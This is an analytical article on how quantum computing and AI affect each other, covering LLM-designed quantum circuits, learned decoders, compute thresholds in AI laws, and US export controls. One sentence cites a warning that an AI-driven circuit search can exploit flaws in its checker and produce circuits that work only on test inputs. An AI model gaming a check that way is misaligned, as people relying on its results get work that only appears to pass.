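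By comparison, the Open Molecules dataset that Meta and its partners released in 2025 contains more than 100 million classical calculations. Developers could use a few thousand results of higher accuracy to correct a model trained on the less accurate ones, and calculations for smaller molecules would take less time. But training on so few extra examples needs almost no additional compute, so demand would grow noticeably only if the improved models were good enough for companies to use them much more. It is too early to estimate how much more they would use them.

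### From a simulated material to a cheaper chip

Quantum simulation could also lower the price of AI compute by identifying better materials for chips. The history of hafnium-based insulators suggests this would be slow. Chipmakers began serious work in the 1990s on replacing the silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's gate, and Intel first sold processors with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007. Hafnium oxide was already a familiar compound, and most of the decade went into depositing it in very thin layers, making it work with the other materials in the transistor, and producing it reliably in a factory.

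If a quantum computer found a promising material in the early 2030s, a similar delay would mean the first chips using it arrived in the 2040s. The gain would also have to be large compared with ordinary progress to be noticeable. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a material that raised it by 20% would be worth between five and six months of progress.

### Circuits designed by language models

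AI's influence on quantum computing is easier to demonstrate than the reverse. In October 2026, Andi Gu and three colleagues from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra published a preprint, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. They asked the language model Claude Mythos 5 to design circuits for eight tasks in chemistry, optimisation, physical simulation, number theory and numerical computing. The circuits would run on the logical qubits of future fault-tolerant machines. The work did not include designing the error correction for those qubits.

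Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) describes how the researchers specified each task in ordinary language and Claude wrote a circuit as a Python program. A separate program checked the circuit and multiplied the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates to get a score, with lower being better. Claude then used the result to improve its next design. The procedure works because the circuits do arithmetic that an ordinary computer can test on one input at a time.

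Claude reduced the number of both qubits and gates in seven of the eight tasks, and the product of the two fell by a factor of between 4.1 and more than 9,100. The smallest reduction was for a chemistry routine. The largest was for part of an optimisation algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry, where the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79. The number of gates must therefore have fallen by a factor of about 115. Lupa.cz attributes the gains to new algorithmic structures, such as swapping data into the right place instead of doing conditional arithmetic.

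The eighth task was modular inversion, a kind of division used in attacks on elliptic-curve encryption. A quantum circuit cannot simply erase its intermediate results, because that would destroy the superposition. It usually has to record the choice it made at each step so it can undo the steps later. In a 53-hour run with occasional human prompts, Claude found a formula that recovers those choices from the remaining numbers, so the circuit does not have to store them.

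The table compares one of the resulting designs for adding two points on an elliptic curve with earlier designs by Luo and colleagues and by Schrottenloher. The counts come from Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
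| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

Claude's design needs 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier one, but Schrottenloher's still does better on the study's own measure of the resources required. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* rightly calls the result a trade-off. Nobody has yet run any of the new circuits on a quantum computer, and tests on sampled inputs do not prove that a circuit always works. One decoder design saves qubits by leaving too little space for about one in 10,000 runs.

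Other groups have reported similar reductions. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, reduced the combined resources needed for two financial calculations by factors of 2.39 and 4.84. When they changed the volatility and correlation of the assets in the first calculation, the adapted circuit lost its advantage, and a new search recovered only a 1.35-fold reduction. They also did not count the resources needed to load the data. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) applies language models to code-breaking, where Gidney's 2025 design needed 6.5 billion gates.

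Language models have made less consistent progress on error correction. *StabilizerBench* (2026) found in April that Claude, Gemini and GPT largely failed to make existing circuits fault-tolerant. By November, *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) had used newer models to generate such circuits. Such results depend heavily on the program that checks them. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) warns that a search can exploit flaws in the checking program and produce circuits that work only on the test inputs.

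### What better circuits would change for AI tasks

Most of these savings would do little for AI. A better circuit uses fewer gates without making each gate cheaper, so it leaves the cost gap of 10^13 per operation unchanged. For neural network arithmetic, it could reduce only the additional factor of about 200 for a 16-bit multiplication. Researchers have refined multiplication circuits for decades, so a large saving is unlikely. Even a circuit that multiplied two numbers with a single gate would only narrow the gap from 2 × 10^15 to 10^13.

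A more generous assumption leads to the same conclusion. If a new design reduced the resources needed for each round of a Grover search by a factor of 9,100, while the classical version stayed the same, the break-even number of training settings would fall from 10^26 to about 10^18. That is still far more than any developer tries. Code-breaking and some chemistry calculations would benefit much more from such a design because they already have exponential speedups.

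A language model could help AI developers more by discovering a new algorithm whose compute needs grow more slowly with problem size. The method in the October preprint is poorly suited to finding one for deep learning, because its evaluator can check whether a circuit performs a specified calculation but cannot test whether a new way of training would work on a large network.

### Learned decoders and gate speed

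Learned decoders, which are neural networks trained to recognise patterns of errors, affect the resources needed for every operation. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) reports that one decoder reduced error rates by a factor of up to 17 and ran thousands of times faster than existing ones. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and Lukin) describes Cascade, a Harvard design that applies the same local rule throughout a code, much as an image-recognition network looks for the same shapes everywhere in a picture. Cascade works on surface codes and high-rate codes.

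A 17-fold lower error rate would save only a little hardware, because error rates fall steeply with code distance. By Su and colleagues' formula, it would allow a distance of about 28 instead of 31 at a physical error rate of 0.1%. Each logical qubit would then need about a fifth fewer physical qubits, and a Toffoli gate in Google's 2021 design would be about 10% faster.

Faster decoding matters more for AI tasks because it shortens the reaction time. But even if gates ran as fast as qubit measurement allows, the cost gap would shrink only from 10^13 to about 2 × 10^10, and a Grover search would need about 4 × 10^20 settings to break even. Many resource estimates already assume fast decoding, so some recent progress makes those estimates more credible but does not improve on them.

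### Competition for money, power and factories

Quantum computing could slow the growth of AI compute if it took resources away from AI data centres, but so far it is much too small to do so. Brevix's *Quantum Computing Briefing* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent in May 2026 for about $2.01 billion in incentives to nine quantum companies, and that IBM committed more than $10 billion over five years. The briefing is automatically generated, so these figures are tentative. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of about $2 billion a day in 2026, so the federal incentives equal about one day of that spending and IBM's five-year commitment equals about five days.

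These figures exclude venture capital and other governments' programmes. Even if total quantum investment were ten times the federal sum in a single year, it would be less than 3% of the four companies' capital spending. Some of the quantum funding comes from research budgets that would not otherwise pay for AI data centres.

Competition for electricity would be similarly minor. A quantum computer that drew ten megawatts for cooling, control and decoding would use about 1% as much power as the New Carlisle site.

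The two industries mostly use different factories too. Superconducting qubits have much larger features than the transistors in an AI chip and do not need TSMC's newest production lines. Silicon qubits could use some of the same advanced equipment, but a few experimental machines would need far fewer wafers than the millions of AI chips made each year. The overlap would grow if quantum computers became a mass-market product, though buyers would first need enough profitable uses for them.

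## Whether AI compute thresholds should count quantum operations

Several laws place duties on AI developers according to how many operations a training run takes, and their definitions don't mention quantum computers. This makes no practical difference today, but a developer who could move part of a training run onto a quantum computer might one day report fewer operations for an equally capable model.

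### The wording of the rules

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

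California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

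New York's RAISE Act originally had broader wording. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a threshold of 10^26 "computational operations", combined with a compute cost of more than $100 million. An amendment replaced this with California's wording, which appears in the text published by the New York State Senate. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

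| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Threshold | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | floating-point |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Amended before it took effect | 10^26, and over $100 million | computational |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |
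| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set a threshold for computing clusters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes it as covering data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20 operations, which the order defined as a rate per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that rate. The owner had to report the hardware whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Google's recent assumptions imply that a quantum computer would perform 67,000 logical operations a second, so it would take about 1.5 × 10^15 of them to reach the threshold.

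### Whether a quantum gate is a floating-point operation

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A floating-point number consists of an integer of fixed length and an exponent. For example, a computer working in decimal could store 6.02 × 10^23 as 602 and 21. A quantum gate changes amplitudes, which are physical properties of the qubits. The quantum computer never stores these amplitudes as floating-point numbers, so a single gate almost certainly falls outside the definition.

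A longer sequence of gates might meet the definition, which doesn't restrict the hardware. With enough Toffoli gates, a quantum computer can multiply two floating-point numbers. That multiplication would presumably count as one operation, even though it takes 200 gates or more. If the inputs were a superposition of a million pairs of numbers, the definition wouldn't settle whether the machine had done one multiplication or a million.

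The American wording leaves similar room for argument. SB 53 does not define an integer operation, so a lawyer could call a Toffoli gate an operation on one-bit integers. The more natural reading is that legislators had ordinary chips in mind, whose specifications settle what counts as an operation.

Under any of these rules, the same quantum circuit could count or not depending on where it ran. Amoussou and colleagues trained the quantum module in their Qwen model by simulating it on ordinary chips, which perform the simulation with floating-point operations. If they had trained it on IBM's quantum processor instead, the gates would probably have added nothing to the total.

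The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) widen what providers must include but still measure compute in FLOP. In the annex, the Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. One permitted method multiplies the number of "GPUs or other hardware units" by their running time, their peak performance and the share of that performance actually used. A quantum processor could be one of the "other hardware units", but it has no peak performance in FLOP per second for this formula. The classical processors that decode its errors do have one, so a provider might have to count them but not the quantum computer.

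The compute behind data from quantum simulations, which will probably be quantum computers' first contribution to AI models, is equally hard to count. For private synthetic data, the guidelines count the forward passes of the model that generated it, including those for discarded samples. A simulation of a molecule has no forward passes. The general rule would seem to cover the simulation, but the provider would have no FLOP figure to report. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt no matter how the developer made it.

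The guidelines also exempt exploratory research that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. A search for good training settings might qualify, whether it runs on a quantum computer or on GPUs.

### One circuit, three counts

A random-circuit experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago shows why there is no simple way to convert quantum gates into FLOP. IBM reports that the original 70-qubit circuit contained 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, or 2,883 in all. An H100 at full speed performs that many FLOP in about three trillionths of a second.

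Officials could instead count the classical work needed to simulate the circuit. The most direct simulation stores all 2^70 amplitudes and updates them at every gate. At roughly ten FLOP per update, this takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. No supercomputer has enough memory to do it. But the simulation Manabe and colleagues ran on 256 H100s took only 37 minutes, so it used at most about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

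| How to count the circuit | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each logical gate as one operation | 2,883 | about 3 × 10^-22 |
| Classical simulation by Manabe and colleagues | at most about 6 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| Direct simulation of every amplitude | about 3 × 10^25 | 300% |

If a rule counted the compute needed for the best known classical simulation, this experiment's official compute figure would have fallen by a factor of about 50,000 within weeks, although the quantum computation itself had not changed. The later ring-shaped circuit would have no reliable figure, because nobody has yet found a practical way to simulate it.

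A rule that counted gates would have to specify whether it meant logical gates or the many physical operations that make up each one. If it counted physical operations, Google's 2021 design would register more than a hundred times as much compute as its more efficient 2026 design for the same calculation. Counting logical gates avoids this, but officials would still have to decide whether to count a Toffoli gate as one operation or as four, since four T gates can replace it.

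None of these numbers indicates what an AI model can do. Compute thresholds depend on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a neural network's prediction errors. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute tends to bring fewer errors, then greater capabilities, then more risk. Each link is imperfect, and nobody has measured even the first one for quantum gates; IBM's circuit was not used to train a model.

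"Effective compute" is a more promising basis for conversion. It measures how much ordinary training compute would be needed for the same result. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and some help from a quantum computer performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The quantum contribution would count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, however many gates it used. To measure this, a developer would have to train comparable models with and without the quantum step, at several sizes. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than a plain total, but much harder to measure.

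### The price of 10^25 operations

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they called optimistic. In its answers to common questions about the AI Act, the European Commission puts the cost in the tens of millions. If H100s rented for $2 to $4 an hour and ran at half their peak speed, which is the speed the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the cost would be $11–22 million.

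Performing 10^25 logical operations on a quantum computer would cost 10^20 dollars at Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 10^5 operations per dollar. That is roughly a million times the world's annual economic output. If each quantum operation cost 10^10 times as much as a classical one, instead of 10^13 times, the total would still be about a thousand times world output.

At 10^5 logical operations per dollar, $100 million buys 10^13 operations, a trillionth of the EU threshold. No developer would therefore avoid a threshold by running the same operations on a quantum computer, and adding quantum operations to the total one for one would not change any model's classification.

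Using quantum hardware to avoid the threshold would make sense only if an algorithm replaced an enormous number of classical operations with relatively few quantum ones. The better the algorithm, the fewer gates there would be to count, so a rule that added gates to FLOP would fail in the only case where it was needed.

### Keeping the present rules

The best argument for leaving the rules alone is that regulators will probably have plenty of warning, since quantum computers are unlikely to do much AI training before the mid-2030s. Small quantum contributions would also fall within the error of up to 30% that the Commission already accepts in estimates of training compute.

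The EU can also respond without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission could lower the threshold if quantum methods made training more efficient, or classify a particular model based on its capabilities. Its power to amend covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, but probably not the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3.

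California has less flexibility to change its definitions. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them. The act's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), do state that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and require further legislation.

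Passing a new law takes less time than building a quantum computer. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. A new algorithm could appear with less notice, but developers would still need a machine able to run it.

### Wording for any kind of operation

Heim and Koessler use the general term "operations" because AI training might one day stop relying mainly on floating-point arithmetic. New York's original phrase, "computational operations", was also not limited to floating-point arithmetic. Legislators who use such general terms don't have to predict which hardware will succeed. The terms would also cover optical and brain-inspired chips, which might become useful for AI sooner than quantum computers.

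The EU has a more immediate reason to consider such a change. Ordinary chips can do integer arithmetic, and a model trained mostly that way might fall outside a definition limited to floating-point numbers. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, but integers are a different number format, so this instruction may not cover them. Adding "integer or" before "floating-point", as in the American rules, would close most of this gap.

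Broader wording would bring quantum computers within the law without specifying how to count their operations. One developer might report logical gates and another physical gates, and their totals could differ by a factor of a million. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by letting a regulator set a counting method for each kind of hardware. But no regulator could yet choose a good method for quantum computers, so for now this power would be useful mainly for other hardware.

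### Disclosing a quantum contribution

A disclosure rule could avoid the problem of converting quantum operations into classical ones. Developers would report which part of training used a quantum processor, how many logical qubits and gates it used, how long it ran, and, where possible, how much classical computing it replaced. Officials would learn when quantum computers started to matter in AI training, and researchers would get evidence for developing a conversion method. The burden would be very small at first, because almost no developers would have anything to report.

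The EU could probably do this without changing the AI Act. The Act's documentation requirements for general-purpose models already cover the computational resources used in training, and mention the number of FLOP only as an example. The Commission has said it will review its guidelines as technology develops, so it could add quantum processors then.

If the rule applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would miss a model that stayed below that number because its developer used a quantum computer. EU documentation duties begin at a much lower level, so the rule would fit better there. It should ignore incidental uses, such as a quantum device that supplies random numbers. It could apply only when a quantum processor had updated the final model's parameters or produced data used to train it.

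### Capability and spending triggers

A capability test is appealing because regulators ultimately care about what a model can do. The test works the same way whether the developer used GPUs, a quantum computer or an unknown kind of chip. The AI Act already allows for such a test, although Caputo expects the 10^25 threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff.

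The main disadvantage of capability tests is that nobody can run them before a model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A large enough quantum speedup would weaken that filter, and officials would have to rely more on testing.

Spending is easier to estimate in advance, and dollars need no conversion between kinds of hardware. The original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test. Revenue doesn't depend on hardware either, but both states apply the revenue test only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so it cannot extend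 the law to models below that threshold.

A spending trigger would need clear rules on cost. An earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, describes a $100 million threshold based on the average market price of cloud computing. GPU time has a market price, but a large quantum computer that a company has built for itself hardly does. The trigger could also cover too much. A company could spend $100 million on quantum computing and get 10^13 logical operations, as many as an H100 performs in FLOP in a hundredth of a second. Spending that much would be a reason to ask what the company had done, but not to assume that its model was dangerous.

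### Larger pressures on the thresholds

Ordinary progress in AI is already changing what the thresholds mean. The EU set its limit in 2023, and by July 2025 Grok 4's estimated training compute was 50 times that limit. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had, however, listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

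As training runs grow and chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let a model below the threshold do what once required a model above it, so there is also a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler consider both effects and conclude that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. A quantum speedup in training would add to the case for lowering it, but the improvements that developers make after the main training run already add far more to that case than any quantum computer has.

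Developers have also shifted more of their compute to the stages after pretraining, the long initial run on a large body of data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Legislators in Europe, California and New York chose to count later training too. This now looks like the better choice because reasoning models depend on much longer reinforcement learning.

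Reasoning models also use a lot of compute to answer questions, which no training threshold counts. Caputo argued in early 2025, when many reports suggested that pretraining was reaching its limits, that capability would therefore stop tracking the size of the training run. Training compute has kept growing since, so the two are still related. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can now differ greatly in capability, depending on how long each is allowed to reason.

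An AI system that could send a number to a code-breaking quantum computer and get back the factors would gain a dangerous ability without any extra training operations, so counting quantum gates in training would not help. The quantum computer would be just as dangerous in the hands of a person, so controls on the machine itself and quantum-resistant encryption would address the risk more directly.

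Exemptions in the counting rules probably also matter more than quantum computers. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model, even if that was many times the smaller model's total. New York's original law explicitly covered models distilled from frontier models.

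### Treaties with FLOP limits

Some researchers want international agreements that would forbid large training runs. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. A 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. On an ordinary reading, neither proposal would count quantum gates toward its limits.

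*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight such proposals, including these two. Most of the measures, such as location registers and production limits, apply to AI chips. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on other kinds of chips. It also does the most to address new hardware, because it would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and into alternatives to today's machine learning.

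Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to later research. But they start from the principle that any hardware with enough capacity to violate the treaty must be under its control, whatever the type of chip. On that principle, the treaty would cover a quantum computer that could make a forbidden model possible, even if the computer performed no FLOP. They also allow for limits in FLOP "or equivalent metric".

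A gap in a treaty ban would be more serious than one in a disclosure law, because a missed model could defeat the treaty's purpose rather than just leave officials with less information. Rival governments might also take years to agree on an amendment. General wording is therefore more valuable in a treaty than in domestic law. Ideally, the treaty would also have a technical body that could add new kinds of hardware and set limits for them.

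### Evidence for changing a rule

Two changes would take very little effort and need no further evidence about quantum computers. The EU could add integer operations to its definition to account for those performed on ordinary chips, and the Commission could add a sentence to its guidelines asking providers to mention any quantum processor that contributed to training.

A mandatory disclosure rule in California or New York would be justified once a developer used a quantum processor for a substantial part of training a competitive model. The 30% margin in the EU guidelines is a reasonable test of "substantial". If the developer would have needed at least 30% more classical compute without the quantum processor, the ordinary FLOP total would no longer be a good enough estimate. The comparison should include loading the data and reading out the result, and should use the best classical method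 available.

Lowering a compute threshold would require evidence that several developers could save training compute by using quantum hardware, or that one could save a very large amount. Regulators would also have to know that the savings applied to general-purpose models. A faster way to train a network on a narrow chemistry problem would not justify a lower threshold for language models.

Adding quantum operations to the total would need the most evidence, because researchers would first have to establish a scaling law by training a series of models with increasing quantum resources and showing that capability improved predictably. They would also need a unit that gave similar results on superconducting, trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines. If capability depended mainly on the algorithm instead, as seems more likely, regulators would do better to use effective compute or capability tests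 than to count gates.

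## Export controls on quantum computers and on AI chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of AI chips and quantum computers under separate rules. The bureau rates a chip by how much arithmetic the chip can do per second, and a quantum computer by how many physical qubits it has and how often its gates fail. The chip rules are meant to keep China and some other countries from building up computing power for advanced AI, while the main worry about quantum computers is that one could eventually break widely used encryption.

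### Qubit numbers and gate errors in the 2024 rule

US export rules identify each controlled product by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) gave quantum computers the number 4A906. Whether a machine needs a licence depends on its number of working physical qubits and its "C-NOT error", the average error of a CNOT gate between neighbouring qubits.

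| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The permitted error rate rises with size because a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still use error correction. The bureau estimates that the tolerable error rate levels off at about 1% for machines with around 2,000 qubits. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems without running circuits of gates.

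The lower limit is 34 qubits because the bureau treats that many very accurate qubits as a sign of engineering skill that could later produce much larger computers. The limit has little to do with what a 34-qubit machine can compute, since an ordinary server can simulate the whole machine by storing all 2^34 amplitudes in about 275 gigabytes of memory.

Exporters need a licence for every destination, including close allies. By default, the bureau approves exports to a group of mostly allied countries and refuses exports to China, Russia and other countries of concern. It decides the remaining applications case by case.

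### Helios and the 100-qubit line

Quantinuum launched its trapped-ion computer Helios, which has 98 physical qubits, in November 2025 and reported an average two-qubit gate error of 0.079%. Under the 2024 rule, a machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error is 0.01% or lower. Helios's error rate is about eight times that limit, so the rule does not cover it.

Helios would need a licence if it had two more ions and the same error rate, because the error limit rises to 0.1% at 100 qubits. Turning its native two-qubit gate into a CNOT takes a couple of extra one-qubit gates, but these would raise the error only to about 0.084%. Quantinuum plans to release Sol, a 192-qubit machine, in 2027, and it would be covered even if its gates were no better than Helios's.

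Google's Willow chip also falls outside the bands. It has 105 qubits, and Google's specification sheet gives a two-qubit error rate of about 0.33% for the version used in error-correction experiments, more than three times the limit for its size. A machine with a 0.4% error rate, which Nasir and Ahmad consider typical of large superconducting chips, would need a licence only if it had at least 500 qubits. A machine with 2,000 qubits would need one even with a 5% error rate, which is far too high for the surface code.

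Physical qubit counts are a poor guide to a machine's importance, even when combined with error rates. Adding two ions to Helios would change its legal status while barely affecting what it can do. The rule also leaves out speed, so it treats an ion machine the same as a superconducting one that runs about a thousand times faster.

Counting logical qubits would measure a quantum computer's usefulness better than counting physical ones, but it would be harder to regulate. The same hardware can hold one well-protected logical qubit or many weakly protected ones, depending on the error-correcting code, and the owner can change the code after delivery. By contrast, an exporter can look up the number of physical qubits and the gate error rates on a specification sheet. A smoother scale, in which the permitted error rose gradually with each added qubit, could still be checked this way and would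 remove the jump at 100 qubits.

### Coolers, components and foreign staff

Exporters also need licences for many of the parts, including some of the refrigerators that cool superconducting qubits to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* puts the limit for cooling systems at 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. Removing even that little heat at such a low temperature takes a large refrigerator, and the smaller ones that laboratories tend to use for basic research fall below the limit.

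The bureau also controls chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below. Most control electronics now sit outside the refrigerator and connect to the qubits through cables, and the number of cables makes it hard to add more qubits. Chips that work in the cold could sit inside the refrigerator instead. Other entries cover amplifiers for reading very weak signals from qubits, equipment for testing qubit chips in the cold, and purified silicon and germanium for qubits that use the spin of an electron.

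The software and technology entries apply to developing or producing components, such as qubit chips and control electronics. They don't normally cover the algorithms that run on a finished machine. This matters for code-breaking because better algorithms have greatly reduced the hardware an attack would need, and researchers published most of that work openly.

US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If applied strictly, this rule would have required licences for many Chinese researchers in American laboratories. The bureau instead issued a general licence that lets them work on quantum technology if their employers report on them every year. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees in the United States, and the bureau wrote that requiring individual licences would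 be "devastating" to progress in the field.

### Total processing performance

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised its limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It scores each chip by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it does more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

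The main entry for chips, 3A090, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and some weaker chips with high performance per unit of area. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips.

Exports that require a licence can sometimes still be approved. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H100 is below both limits.

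### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For several years, Chinese companies could legally rent capacity on chips they couldn't buy, using data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). A new rule, effective since 19 November 2026, restricts this.

A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the site will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work among sites, because the total includes linked data centres that share resources or workloads.

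The rule can also apply to chips that arrived earlier. National Law Review (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts using its chips for restricted customers. Data centres that were already providing this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027). Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers, and if the operator can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes the supplier knew of the restricted use. One exemption covers systems used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

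Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 TPP each, which matches the H100. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has nearly 2,000 times the computing capacity of those 760 chips.

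The new rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published that rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The older rule divided the world into three tiers and gave most countries a quota of AI chips. It also required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. The new rule drops both measures but requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

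WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the 12 million limit notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. The law firm also questions whether the bureau has the legal authority to regulate remote access. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have explicitly given it this authority, but Congress hasn't passed it. If a court ruled against the bureau, Chinese companies could again rent large numbers of chips abroad.

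### Renting time on a quantum computer

Neither set of rules covers ordinary remote use of a quantum computer. The November rule applies to items in the chip entries and related software and technology, which do not include 4A906. The 2024 quantum rule applies to exports of machines, components, software and technical know-how. A customer in Shanghai who sends a circuit to a quantum computer in Colorado and gets back measurement results receives none of these.

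In earlier guidance on cloud computing, which WilmerHale quotes, the bureau said that export rules do not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The November rule makes an exception to this for AI chips, so the guidance presumably still applies to quantum computers. Sanctions and restrictions on military customers could still prevent some sales. A hybrid service might fall under the November rule if it gave a Chinese company access to more than 760 H100s alongside the quantum processor, but only because of the H100s.

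Adding 4A906 to the November rule would change nothing, because the rule measures access in total processing performance (TPP). If each logical operation counted as a one-bit operation, a quantum computer running at the speed Google assumes would have a TPP below one ten-millionth. It would take over 100 trillion such machines to exceed the limit.

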